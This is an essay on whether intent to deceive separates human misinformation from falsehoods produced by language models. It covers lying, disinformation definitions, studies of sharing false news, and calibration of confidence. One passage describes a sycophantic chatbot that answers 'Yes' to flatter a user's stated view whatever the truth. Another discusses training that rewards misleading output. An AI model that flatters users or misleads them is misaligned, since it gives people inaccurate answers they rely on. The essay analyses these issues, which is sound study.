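# Intent to Deceive in Human Misinformation and in Text Generated by Language Models

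## The claim about intent, and the terms it uses

Intent to deceive is the aim of making someone believe something that one thinks is false. It commonly distinguishes a lie from a mistake, and many researchers and governments also use it to separate disinformation from other false content. Intent is harder to judge in text from language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models sometimes produce fluent false statements that have no support in their data or sources, which engineers call hallucinations. People disagree about whether anything in the program amounts to knowing that a statement is false or wanting to mislead.

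A common view holds that no person or system intends to deceive when a language model generates a falsehood, and that this changes who can be to blame. Shao (2025) gives a version of this view in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the generated summary in its search results, presented as fact an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Shao points out that Google did not intend to mislead anyone and that the system had no understanding of accuracy. On this account, such falsehoods arise "without explicit belief systems, epistemic intent, or communicative goals", whereas most research on misinformation assumes a human being with motives and beliefs.

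Spelled out, the view is an argument in five steps:

1. A human author has a sense of how certain they are of what they write.
2. A human author chooses whether to mislead.
3. These two facts make the author accountable for what they write.
4. A language model has neither the sense of certainty nor the choice.
5. So generated falsehood differs in kind from human misinformation, and nobody can hold the model to account for it.

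To be accountable, here, is to be open to a justified demand to defend, correct or pay for what one said.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as stated. Even if a sense of certainty and a choice about misleading are enough to make a person accountable, something else might be enough too, such as publishing a sentence under one's own name or making money from it. Premise 4 leads to the conclusion only if premise 3 means that there is no accountability without certainty and choice, and that claim is much easier to doubt. Even if it is true, it shows only that the model is not accountable. The company that runs the model and the newspaper that prints its output both employ people who have certainties and make choices.

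The premises also need different kinds of evidence. "The sense of certainty in people and in models" tests premise 1 and the half of premise 4 about certainty. "Whether a model says what it represents as false" and "Whether a model misleads on purpose" test the other half of premise 4. "Intent in human misinformation" and "Indifference to truth" test premise 2. "Assertion, commitment and who answers for the words" and "How courts assign fault for generated falsehoods" address premise 3. "What readers can detect, and whom they blame" presents evidence that bears on the conclusion, and "What intent does and does not distinguish" assesses the conclusion as a whole.

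### One false sentence, four authors

Suppose a clinic has always had its licence, so the sentence "The clinic lost its licence in March" is false. The owner of a rival clinic, who knows this, posts the sentence on a neighbourhood forum to draw patients away. A neighbour who has misread a notice about the licence renewal writes the same thing. A third person reposts the claim without checking it. Finally, somebody choosing a doctor asks a language model about the clinic, and the model outputs the sentence in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

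| Author | What they believe | What they want | What others could ask them to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | The sentence is false | Readers to believe it and leave the clinic | The falsehood, the attempt to mislead, the clinic's losses |
| Neighbour | The sentence is true | To warn people | A correction, and perhaps the careless reading |
| User who reposts | Perhaps that it is true, perhaps nothing either way | To pass on news, or to get attention | A correction, and the failure to check |
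| Language model | Open: does any internal state track whether the sentence is true? | Open: does it aim at any effect on the reader? | Open: does the model answer, or its developer, or its operator, or nobody? |

The words are the same in all four cases, so a reader who has only the words cannot tell which author they came from. The neighbour's case is already a problem for the strong reading of premise 3, because the neighbour did not wish to mislead anyone and yet the clinic can fairly demand a correction. A defender of the argument may reply that the demand is fair because the neighbour was able to feel doubt and check again. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the premise. Accountability would then depend on what an author is capable of, regardless of what the author was thinking at the time, and the defender would also have to show, in premise 4, that models lack this ability.

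### Lies, deception, misinformation and disinformation

*Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of lying as saying something one believes to be false with the intent to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* calls a statement untruthful if the speaker believes it to be false. The rival and the neighbour say the same false thing, but only the rival lies. Several philosophers now reject the requirement that a liar intend to deceive.

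Deception is wider than lying in one respect, since it needs no statement. To deceive someone is to bring them, on purpose, to a belief that one takes to be false. The rival could do it by pinning a forged closure notice to the clinic's door, or by keeping silent at the right moment, whereas nobody can lie merely by leaving something out. (Philosophers also disagree about whether keeping a person from a true belief counts as deceiving them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.)

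Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever its author believed or wanted. Disinformation usually means misinformation that people spread in order to mislead, though some definitions don't require intent. The European Commission, however, uses "misinformation" only for content that people share without harmful intent, so the two terms exclude each other. It calls false content disinformation if someone spreads it to deceive or for economic or political gain. The first, wider sense of "misinformation" is more useful for comparing people with models, because it lets us call the clinic sentence misinformation before we settle whether anyone meant to deceive.

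Shao also uses the wide sense, defining misinformation as content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether it comes from ignorance, error or deliberate deception. This makes the conclusion of the five-step argument harder to reach, because both the model's sentence about the clinic and the neighbour's count as misinformation. Any difference in kind must then come from how the falsehood arises. Shao points to gaps in the training data, a training process that outsiders cannot inspect and weak filtering of the results. But the neighbour also had a poor source and no one to check the post. The differences Shao lists are differences in mechanism, and it takes a further argument to show that they amount to a difference in kind. Shao also describes hallucinations as a form of misinformation at the start of the commentary but as something different from misinformation at the end.

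### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers. If a model gives "March" a probability of 0.2 after "The clinic lost its licence in", then "March" will come up in about one run in five. The probabilities come from training. Developers first adjust the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually came next in an enormous body of text. Later, people rate the model's answers, and developers fit a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the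 language model so that its answers score well. Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding, and reward the outputs that pass. Many products also add search results or instructions to the text that the model continues.

Sampling by itself does not involve looking up the clinic, and a sentence can be probable for reasons unrelated to its truth. The model may still carry information about whether the sentence is true, since computing a good probability for the next token may require it. Researchers can investigate by experiment whether models have this information.

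### The claim that there is no intent behind the words

The best-known statement of premise 4 is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). It holds that generated text is "not grounded in communicative intent", meaning that nobody is trying to get anything across by it, and that the text rests on no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. The argument comes from linguistics. People who talk to each other share common ground, have things they want to convey, and keep track of what the other person thinks. Readers bring the same habits to any text in a language they know, even text with nobody behind it. A model's training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, so the paper concludes that readers supply whatever coherence they find in its output. It calls the model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together sequences of words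 according to how likely they are to occur together.

Bender and her co-authors had in mind systems trained almost entirely to predict text. In an October 2024 interview in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that in late 2020 most people used language models as components of transcription or translation software. She and her co-authors were unsure whether they could justify writing about generated text at all. Training on human ratings later became standard for chatbots, which weakens the argument from training data because the raters are at least readers of some kind.

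Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think that chatbots produce meaningful sentences but still doubt that they have communicative intentions. Their reasons apply to models with the later training. A reward model, as they describe it, scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to texts that convey one particular proposition. Their example is a flattering chatbot. A user asks which of P and Q is right and adds that they think it is P. The bot outputs "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because the reward model gives higher scores to answers containing "yes". An intention also commits a person to an outcome and rules out other options, and it is unclear whether maximising a score does this. Finally, the ratings reflect the pooled preferences of hired raters and have no direct connection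 with what the current user believes.

These reasons are serious, but they concern a mechanism and do not prove the claim. Stone and Stojnić themselves write only that chatbots "may well lack" such intentions. The first reason also seems weaker when a model is trained on answers that can be checked, because rewarding the right solution to an equation favours one proposition over its rivals.

Some philosophers go further and conclude that generated text means nothing at all. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) consider a woman who says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They argue that the meaning of all words, not just ambiguous ones, depends on such intentions, and that models have none. Stone and Stojnić answer with the example of a doctor who accidentally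 sends a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which was written for a child at school. The doctor did not intend to tell the nurse anything, but a nurse who carries out a test at four can rightly claim to have followed instructions.

The five-step argument depends on Stone and Stojnić being right, because its conclusion is about generated falsehood and a string without meaning cannot be false. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's output contained no false claim about the clinic, so there is no generated falsehood to compare with what the neighbour wrote.

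Communicative intent also differs from the two facts in premise 4. The rival who pins up a forged notice intends to deceive without intending to communicate anything in their own name, and a sense of certainty needs no audience. So one could accept that models have no communicative intentions and still ask whether they register how likely a sentence is to be true, or select sentences for the false beliefs these will produce. The other two denials of 2021 come closer to premise 4, and both can be tested by experiment. An early result on the reader's state of mind comes from *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. The study used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on six models from four families. The probe could recover whether a user who shared something wanted recognition or an evaluation, even in versions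 without the later training, though three of the six models did not act on this information by default. This is a single preprint, and having information about what a user wants is very different from wanting to mislead that user, but the result is evidence against the claim that there is no model of the reader at all.

In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender repeated that the only input to language models is linguistic form. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) propose replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output". They argue that wanted and unwanted outputs do not fundamentally differ on the system's side, and that only people who interpret them can tell them apart. This is correct as a description of sampling, but as a claim about everything that happens inside a model it is a prediction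 that would fail if a model's internal states differed reliably between its true and false statements.

### Who answers for a machine's utterances

Bender's later work gives accountability a more central role. In *Meaning making with artificial agents*, a talk in Seattle, Bender (2024) used the idea of a public commitment: what a speaker is on record as having said, given the conventional meaning of the words, common sense and how the sentences relate to each other. For example, someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks a friend if it is raining. If the friend says "yes", they are committed to the claim that it is raining, but can still deny having given any advice about the umbrella. Bender holds that a person whose public commitments turn out to be false is either lying or misinformed. This fits the rival, who is lying, and the neighbour, who is misinformed. It fits the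 user who reposts less well, since someone who never formed a view of the clinic has no false belief about it.

Bender left open the question, "Who or what is accountable for a machine's utterances?" The answer is easy for simple devices. A "No parking" sign represents the intent of the people who put it up, and a calculator represents the intent of the people who built it to give accurate results. But nobody has decided on the specific content of a chatbot's output, and Bender asks which person or organisation would want to be accountable for it. She does not conclude that no one is accountable. When Google displays a passage from a web page as the answer to a search, she treats the page as committed to the passage and Google as committed to its being an answer.

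The 2021 paper is an awkward basis for the five-step argument. In a footnote, Bender and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish real communicative intent from software that merely steers a model's style or topic. The test is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, "has accountability for the truth of the utterances produced". The footnote therefore uses accountability to establish intent, while the five-step argument uses missing intent to establish missing accountability, so relying on both would be circular. If the clinic's sentence came from a chatbot whose operator must answer for it, the footnote's test would also give a different result from the one premise 4 needs, with no change in the model.

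## Intent in human misinformation

Premise 2 of the five-step argument is that a human author chooses whether to mislead. If that choice separates human misinformation from generated falsehood, most human misinformation should involve it. Philosophers disagree about whether a liar must want to deceive anyone, even though lying is seemingly the clearest case, and they disagree even more about disinformation. Experiments suggest that most people who share false news are not trying to mislead.

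### The four conditions for a lie

Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the traditional definition of lying into four conditions. The speaker must make a statement, believe it is false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it is true.

A statement needs conventional signs, such as words, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. On the traditional definition, a liar must believe the statement is false, but it can be true. In Sartre's short story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner thinks this is false, so he is lying, even though the comrade has in fact gone there. A speaker can also try to deceive without lying. When John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she is trying to deceive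 John, because she went out with her former boyfriend the night before.

The condition about the addressee also excludes some deceptive talk. Suppose two criminals know that the FBI is tapping their phone, and one mentions a false meeting time to fool the agents. He is speaking to his partner, so on the traditional definition he does not lie to the agents. Finally, the requirement of intent to deceive excludes actors, novelists and people telling jokes, who say false things without wanting anyone to believe them.

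### Lies that nobody is supposed to believe

People sometimes seem to lie without wanting to deceive anyone. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated in an exam, which the dean knows. The student has heard that the dean never punishes anyone who does not confess, and so says "I didn't cheat" without expecting to be believed. In Carson's other example, a witness gives false testimony about a defendant, despite overwhelming evidence, because he is afraid of the defendant's associates. Roy Sorensen calls such statements bald-faced lies. One of his examples is Takhlef, a government minder in Iraq, who told a Western journalist that everything Saddam Hussein had done was good and everything he would do would be good. Takhlef knew that the journalist knew he was lying.

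Carson and Sorensen therefore drop the intent to deceive, and they need another condition to avoid counting actors and jokers as liars. For Carson, a lie is a false statement that the speaker does not believe, made in a setting where the speaker thereby guarantees its truth. Sorensen requires an assertion instead of a guarantee, and defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". Both replacements bring lying closer to accountability, because other people can hold a speaker to a guarantee.

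Carson also loosens the condition about belief. He thinks it is enough that the speaker does not believe the statement. Seana Shiffrin likewise holds that people lie when they assert a claim without qualification but have no view on it. The user who reposts the clinic sentence without any opinion about it would then be lying, provided that reposting is a way of asserting.

Carson's guarantee condition is hard to apply consistently to his own examples. He says that two hardened negotiators do not lie when they misstate the highest price they would pay, because each knows that the other gives no guarantee. But the student and the dean understand each other just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if mutual knowledge cancels the guarantee in a negotiation, it should also cancel it in the dean's office, so the student is not lying on Carson's definition either. Sorensen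 makes a similar complaint, and Carson replies that Sorensen has never fully defined assertion.

### Replies in defence of the intent condition

One way to save the traditional definition is to deny that bald-faced lies are lies. Jessica Keiser argues that the witness asserts nothing, because in her view the false testimony is a move in a courtroom game that has its own rules and is separate from conversation. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023), in *Don't be deceived*, object that it is then unclear how a court could convict the witness of perjury, which requires a statement that the speaker knows to be false or does not believe. They also doubt that anyone can distinguish such games from conversation in the way Keiser needs, since buying things and asking for directions follow scripts too.

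Their own solution is that the witness does intend to deceive the court. Everyone in the room knows the truth, but the court as an institution can still put the testimony on record and treat it as true. They revise the traditional definition so that a liar need only intend to deceive at least one hearer, and they count institutions as hearers. This preserves the intent condition, but it implies that deception need not change what any person thinks. A court has records and procedures rather than beliefs, so a witness could "deceive" it even if every human being involved knew the truth.

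In *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, Daniel Harris treats some bald-faced lies as irrational attempts to deceive. An obviously drunk man who insists that he has not been drinking may have briefly persuaded himself that the lie will work. Jennifer Lackey requires only that the liar intend to conceal information, but the student seems to have nothing left to conceal from a dean who already knows about the cheating.

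The hardest cases for these replies involve speakers who want to help. Krstić (2021) uses Pinocchio, the children's story character whose nose grows when he lies. Pinocchio tells the police something he believes to be false but does not intend to mislead them about anything or hide any information. *Can you lie without intending to deceive* (2019) describes a similar speaker, who lies in order to tell the hearer the truth and expects the hearer to recognise this. Here the speaker does not hope to fool a court or any other institution.

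Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people ordinarily call a lie, which researchers can test. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*, gave short stories to 216 students in an introductory philosophy course and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the main character had lied. Bald-faced lies scored 6.88 on average and ordinary lies 6.89. Coleman and Kay had found a much wider gap in 1981, with 4.70 for a statement made without intent to deceive and 6.96 for an ordinary lie.

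People call bald-faced lies lies, but this doesn't show whether they think the speaker intended to deceive. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska report that Jörg Meibauer's participants judged all the typical bald-faced lies he gave them to be both lies and deceptive. Krstić and Wiegmann tested cases in which the speaker relied on a sign, such as blushing, to let the hearer work out the truth. Their participants judged instead that these speakers had lied without intending to deceive. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska suspect that such statements are closer to irony than to lying, because the speaker wants to communicate something true.

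This dispute has limited bearing on language models, because both sides require that the speaker believe the statement to be false, or at least not believe it to be true. The model in the clinic example would not become a liar merely because philosophers dropped the intent condition. It might not even make a statement. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's commonly accepted definition is that making a statement means using an expression that one believes has a standard use, and intending the audience to recognise that use. If models have no such beliefs and intentions, they cannot lie in this sense, whatever their internal states represent as false.

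### Disinformation and the function of misleading

Most definitions of disinformation mention intent. In 2011 the philosopher Luciano Floridi defined it as misinformation that someone purposefully conveys to mislead the receiver. The rival's post about the clinic fits this definition, unlike the neighbour's. Fallis (2015) argues in *What Is Disinformation?* that Floridi's definition leaves out content that is just as dangerous. For Fallis, the important features of disinformation are that it is likely to create false beliefs and that this is not accidental.

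Disinformation can be true. When pursuers who did not recognise Saint Athanasius asked him where the traitor Athanasius was, he misled them by truthfully answering "Not far away." A television commercial showed a cockroach killer beating a competitor's product. Nothing it showed was literally false, but the advertiser had used cockroaches bred to resist the competitor's poison.

Fallis also describes side-effect disinformation, whose creators foresee that it might mislead some people but do not aim to mislead them. One example is a website that advertised a town in Minnesota as a tropical paradise in order to teach people how to spot false information online. The site had to be misleading, because an obvious fake would have taught people nothing, but its creator did not want anyone to go on believing it. Another example is the errors that researchers planted in Wikipedia to see how long corrections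 would take.

The most important case for comparing people with models is adaptive disinformation, where the source neither intends nor foresees that anyone will form a false belief. Fallis takes the idea from biology. About 10 to 15% of animals' alarm calls are given when there is no threat. Others of the same species run away, and the caller eats the food they leave behind. A bird or squirrel need not understand that other animals have beliefs to do this. It only has to learn that a certain sound is followed by food. But the call brings food because it misleads the others, and that food is why the false calls continue.

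Something can have a function that nobody intended. The heart's function is to pump blood because animals whose hearts pumped blood survived. More generally, an effect is a function when it helps explain why the thing that produces it exists or keeps recurring. The explanation can be a designer's intention, as with a chair, but it can also be evolution or learning. Fallis applies this to people who run websites promoting conspiracy theories they sincerely believe. Their false claims attract readers who find them convincing, and the attention rewards the people running the sites for publishing more. Satire attracts readers because it is funny, so misleading them plays no part in its success.

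Fallis concluded that disinformation is misleading information that has the function of misleading someone, either because a person designed it to mislead or because its source systematically benefits when it does. Floridi answered that such refinements are not worth the effort, comparing them to measuring the distance between two cities in centimetres when someone ordering rails to connect them needs it only in metres. Fallis replied that true, side-effect and adaptive disinformation are common in practice and can be quite dangerous.

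Keith Raymond Harris (2023) raises a better objection in *Beyond Belief*. He suggests that people often call conspiracy theories disinformation because somebody is often using them to manipulate an audience. Without a manipulator, they may simply be misinformation. In *Fake News!*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2023) raise another difficulty. Parents who doubt vaccines share false claims with each other in good faith, and those claims can be especially well suited to misleading people. If misleading people is the function of such claims, much of what people usually call misinformation becomes disinformation.

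### Disinformation without intent or function

Mona Simion goes further than Fallis and defines disinformation solely by its effect on knowledge, as content disposed to generate or increase ignorance in normal conditions. Rambod, Samadi and Eslami, in *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance*, give the probabilistic version. Content *r* is disinformation about a true proposition *p* when Pr(*p* | *r*) < Pr(*p*), meaning that *p* is less probable once *r* is added to the audience's evidence. If a resident's evidence makes it 95% likely that the clinic has its licence, the sentence about March, from a source the resident has reason to trust, might lower this to 60%. The sentence is then disinformation for that resident, regardless of who wrote it or why.

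The content need not be false either. Simion imagines a village journalist who is too easily impressed by scientific disagreement and reports, truthfully, that some scientists doubt the safety of vaccines. Viewers become less willing to accept what experts say. The journalist did not want this and gained nothing from it, but Simion considers the report a classic case of disinformation. In another of Simion's cases, a black-box AI (one whose workings people cannot inspect) learns to spread false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, although its designers never intended this.

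In *On Conceptual Disinformation*, Simion and Kelp (2026) argue that disinformation requires neither the intention nor the function of misleading. Their examples are conspiracy theorists who believe their own claims and black-box AI systems. The conspiracy theorists count against requiring an intention, but they count against Fallis's function requirement only if nothing rewards them for misleading people. Fallis had already used conspiracy theorists as examples of disinformation that has the function of misleading without the intention.

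The AI system is also a less clear counterexample than it seems, because its status depends on what the system learned from. If training reinforced the vaccine claims because people believed them, the system would have kept producing them because they misled people. Fallis allows for functions of this kind even when the source does not benefit. If the claims were a by-product of training for something else, they would have no such function, and the example would work as Simion intends. Even then, Keith Harris would call the result misinformation or fake news, though he concedes that the disagreement may come down to intuition.

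Unlike Floridi's definition, which is too narrow, Simion's is too broad. Suppose someone tells you truthfully that it is raining, and you know that Mary dislikes rain. You now have less reason to think that she is out walking. If she is out walking anyway, the weather report counts as disinformation about Mary under Simion's definition. Simion accepts this result. She thinks that calling the report disinformation sounds wrong only because nobody was asking about Mary.

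In a more troubling example, Rambod and colleagues cite studies in which parents who distrusted vaccines became more convinced that vaccines cause autism after reading accurate information about the MMR vaccine. They argue that, on Simion's definition, this information was disinformation for those parents. This argument confuses evidence with belief. Simion's probability measures how well a person's evidence supports a claim, while the studies show what parents came to believe. Accurate safety data can strengthen the evidence that a vaccine is safe while making a suspicious reader believe it less. The rain example does not depend on this confusion, so the general objection still holds.

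Rambod and colleagues propose combining the two accounts, so that content is disinformation only if it tends to generate ignorance and does so as part of a misleading function. They classify the misleading output of a fully autonomous black-box system as "epistemic pollution", unless it is part of a practice that people guide or profit from.

### What the definitions imply for the clinic

The table below applies these definitions to the sentence "The clinic lost its licence in March".

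| Definition of disinformation | Rival | Neighbour | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi: false content that someone conveys in order to mislead | Yes | No | No, unless the model or a person using it intends to mislead |
| Fallis: misleading content with the function of misleading | Yes | No, unless something rewards the neighbour for misleading people | No for a chance error; yes if training or profit reinforces such errors because they mislead |
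| Simion: content disposed to generate ignorance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rambod and colleagues: content that generates ignorance as part of a misleading function | Yes | No | No for a chance error; yes as part of a campaign that people guide |

Fallis also thinks that content can acquire the function of misleading after publication. In his view, if the source sees that people believe something false and could correct it but does not, it is no longer an accident that the content misleads them. If the clinic complains and the company running the chatbot leaves the answer in place, the answer could therefore become disinformation without any change in the model.

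Simion's definition of disinformation requires neither intent nor function, so it is the only one that covers the model's sentence in every case, and it also covers the neighbour's. Simion accepts this because she thinks people can disinform others blamelessly. But then calling something disinformation no longer accuses anyone, and a forum that wants to ban the rival but only correct the neighbour needs another word for the difference. Fallis's definition preserves more of the distinction, but applying it requires knowing why a falsehood keeps recurring, which may be as hard to find out as what somebody intended.

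Weatherall and O'Connor note that many legal frameworks depend on corrupt intent, so the distinction between misinformation and disinformation matters to courts. It matters less to anyone measuring harm. They argue that a false meme about race and intelligence does the same damage whether it comes from a white supremacist, a foreign government or somebody who wants clicks. They also note that one person may post a claim knowing it is false and another may repeat it sincerely, so the same words can be disinformation and then misinformation. *Information hazards as activity and content* addresses this by treating misinformation as either a kind of content or an activity, and disinformation only as an activity. Intent would then describe what each person did in posting the claim, not the claim itself.

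### Why people pass on false news

We cannot learn from the definitions how often people who spread falsehoods mean to mislead. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) made the best-known attempt to measure this in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. They found that a headline's truth strongly affected whether people judged it accurate, but had little effect on whether they said they would share it. Many participants were apparently willing to share headlines they would not have called accurate.

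To find out why, the researchers asked some participants to rate the accuracy of each headline before deciding whether to share it. The share of false headlines that people were willing to pass on fell from about 30% to about 15%. The researchers attributed this drop to inattention, meaning that people had been able to tell that the headlines were false but had not stopped to think about it. They then sorted the false headlines that people still wanted to share by whether the participant had rated them as accurate. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that inattention accounted for 51.2% of decisions to share false headlines and confusion about accuracy for 33.1%. In the remaining 15.8%, people shared headlines that they had recognised as false.

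Nieman Lab attributes the last group's sharing to partisanship, but the experiment could not show that these participants wanted to deceive anyone. People also share things they know to be false because they are funny, or to mock whoever wrote them. The 15.8% could instead understate knowing sharing, because a question about accuracy may embarrass some people into not sharing headlines they already knew were false, and the calculation would count them as inattentive. People may also behave differently in a survey than on their own accounts. The 15.8% is therefore a rough estimate of how often people knowingly share falsehoods, and a weaker estimate of how often they intend to deceive.

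Nearly 60% of participants who completed a survey said it was "extremely important" to share only accurate content, and about another 25% said it was "very important". People can easily give such answers without meaning them, but the inattention account explains how they could be sincere. According to *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, people can tell truth from falsehood and prefer not to share inaccurate news, but they share it anyway because their limited attention is on something else about the post.

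Other experiments support this account. In *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, people distinguished true from false headlines much better when asked about accuracy than when asked about sharing. Asking some participants to first rate the accuracy of one headline unrelated to COVID-19 nearly tripled the difference between their willingness to share true and false headlines. A later paper, *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, reports that the effect of such reminders holds up across studies. There is also evidence that honest error plays a part. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, a study of Chinese readers, participants were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had failed to recognise it as false. However, they had judged each claim before being asked about sharing it, which may have made them pay more attention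 to accuracy than usual.

Given these results, premise 2 is wrong as a description of what usually happens when people spread false news, because most of them do not seem to choose whether to mislead. A defender can still claim that people are able to make this choice, and the accuracy reminders support that, since a single question is enough to change what people share. But this weaker claim does not let someone who reads a false post assume that its sender intended anything by it. The typical human sharer is much more like the neighbour, or the user who reposts, than the rival.

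### People who originate falsehoods

All of these experiments gave participants headlines written by other people, so they did not measure the writers' intent. Intent to deceive is probably more common among people who invent falsehoods. The rival, for example, had to make up a story about the licence, which is hard to do by accident. Weatherall and O'Connor describe websites that appeared around the 2016 US election and posed as small independent news organisations by copying the names, web addresses and page designs of real ones. The disguise would be hard to explain if the owners did not care whether readers took the stories for news.

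It is less obvious what these owners wanted readers to believe. Some people write fake news to attract clicks and sell advertising. Regina Rini argues that they still intend to deceive, because a false story spreads only if it reaches credulous readers. Romy Jaster and David Lanius think that some authors do not care whether their stories are true, which would make this kind of fake news bullshit in Frankfurt's sense.

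Governments sometimes seem to spread false stories to leave people unable to trust anything, rather than to make them believe a particular story. After the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian outlets published a series of incompatible explanations, including an attack by Ukrainian fighter jets and a failed NATO attempt on Putin's private plane. Keith Harris points out that this would be a poor way to make people believe any one of them. He therefore holds that disinformation requires an intention to manipulate, but not an intention to create false beliefs. If intent to deceive means wanting people to believe something false, a campaign like this one could lack that intent and still be dishonest.

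People can also originate a falsehood without intending to deceive. The *Chicago Tribune* announced "Dewey Defeats Truman" in 1948 because its editors believed it, and the neighbour who misread the notice about the clinic also started a false story in good faith. A person who sincerely passes on a claim may still be carrying out somebody else's plan. Fallis gives the example of a press secretary who innocently repeats a falsehood for a boss who intends to mislead the public. The secretary's statement is disinformation because of the boss's intent. Similarly, if a rival planted the story about the licence where a chatbot would pick it up, the generated sentence would have an intent to deceive behind it even if the model had none.

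## The sense of certainty in people and in models

Premise 1 of the five-step argument is that human authors have a sense of how certain they are, and premise 4 is that language models do not. In people, this sense is a feeling, which psychologists have compared for decades with how often people are right. Nobody knows whether models feel anything, but they compute probabilities and can output sentences such as "I'm 90% sure". Researchers can compare both with the truth in much the same way.

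### How well people's certainty tracks the truth

Someone trying to recall the capital of Australia usually gets an answer together with a feeling that it is right, or that it might not be. To tell others how sure they are, they have to turn this feeling into a number or a phrase. They can go wrong at either step, by feeling sure of something false or by describing a mild feeling as complete certainty.

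Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a person answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and another 50 with 60% confidence. If they are calibrated, 45 of the 90% answers and 30 of the 60% answers will be right. If only 35 of the 90% answers are right, their accuracy on those is 70%, so they are overconfident by 20 percentage points. Someone who knows none of the answers to a set of true-or-false questions can still be calibrated by tossing a coin for each one and claiming 50% confidence every time. To be useful, a sense of certainty also has to be stronger for right answers than for wrong ones.

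In 1977 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how often people are right when they feel completely sure. When participants gave an answer a probability of 1.00, they were wrong about 20% of the time. They were willing to bet money on these answers, so they were probably not exaggerating their confidence.

Practice with prompt feedback greatly reduces overconfidence. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that when forecasters give rain a 70% chance, it rains 70% of the time. It contrasts them with the experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who were often confident about events that then didn't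 happen. Overconfidence also depends on the questions asked. It is relatively high for general-knowledge questions, and can disappear or even reverse with other selections of questions.

Other attempts to reduce overconfidence have mostly failed. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, suspected that even the few successful methods worked by hinting to people how they should change their answers, which would make them better calibrated without improving their sense of how much they knew.

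So premise 1 is true, but the sense of certainty it describes is only a rough guide to accuracy unless the author has had the kind of feedback forecasters get. People who post about local clinics rarely get it, and the neighbour who misread the licence notice probably felt quite sure.

### The limits of introspection

People know even less about how they arrived at their beliefs. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. Some participants did not notice a stimulus that had strongly influenced their response, and others noticed it but did not realise that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own responses using general theories about what would plausibly cause them, so an onlooker with the same theories could give the same explanation.

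Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues later found an effect they named choice blindness. They showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Most participants did not notice, and many explained why they had preferred that face.

Other psychologists objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report on. A reanalysis of one of the original experiments found that its participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. The safer conclusion is therefore that such access is patchy rather than absent.

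These findings are mainly about why people judge as they do, while premise 1 is about how sure they are. A person can be aware of doubting a rumour without knowing where they heard it. But the findings do matter when a human author defends a claim by saying "I thought about it carefully", because that report may be a reconstruction even if it is sincere. And if people's reports about themselves are partly inferences that an outside observer could make, we cannot fairly dismiss a model's reports about itself merely because they might be inferences too.

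### What a model's confidence can mean

People who ask how confident a model is may mean the probability of the next token, the probability that an answer is correct, or the confidence expressed in the model's text.

The probability of the next token measures how likely a particular wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. In the clinic example, the model gave "March" a probability of 0.2. This does not mean the sentence is 80% likely to be false, because some of the remaining probability may belong to other ways of making nearly the same claim, such as "early March" or "the spring".

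The probability that an answer is correct applies to the claim, however it is worded. Researchers often estimate it by giving the model a question with a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true or false, and measuring the probability the model assigns to the token "True". In the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues called this probability P(True) and found that it helped predict whether a model's answers were right. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

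A language model can state its confidence in a sentence such as "I'm 90% sure". The model samples this sentence like any other, so the 90% need not match any probability it has computed. It might produce confident phrases simply because they scored well in training.

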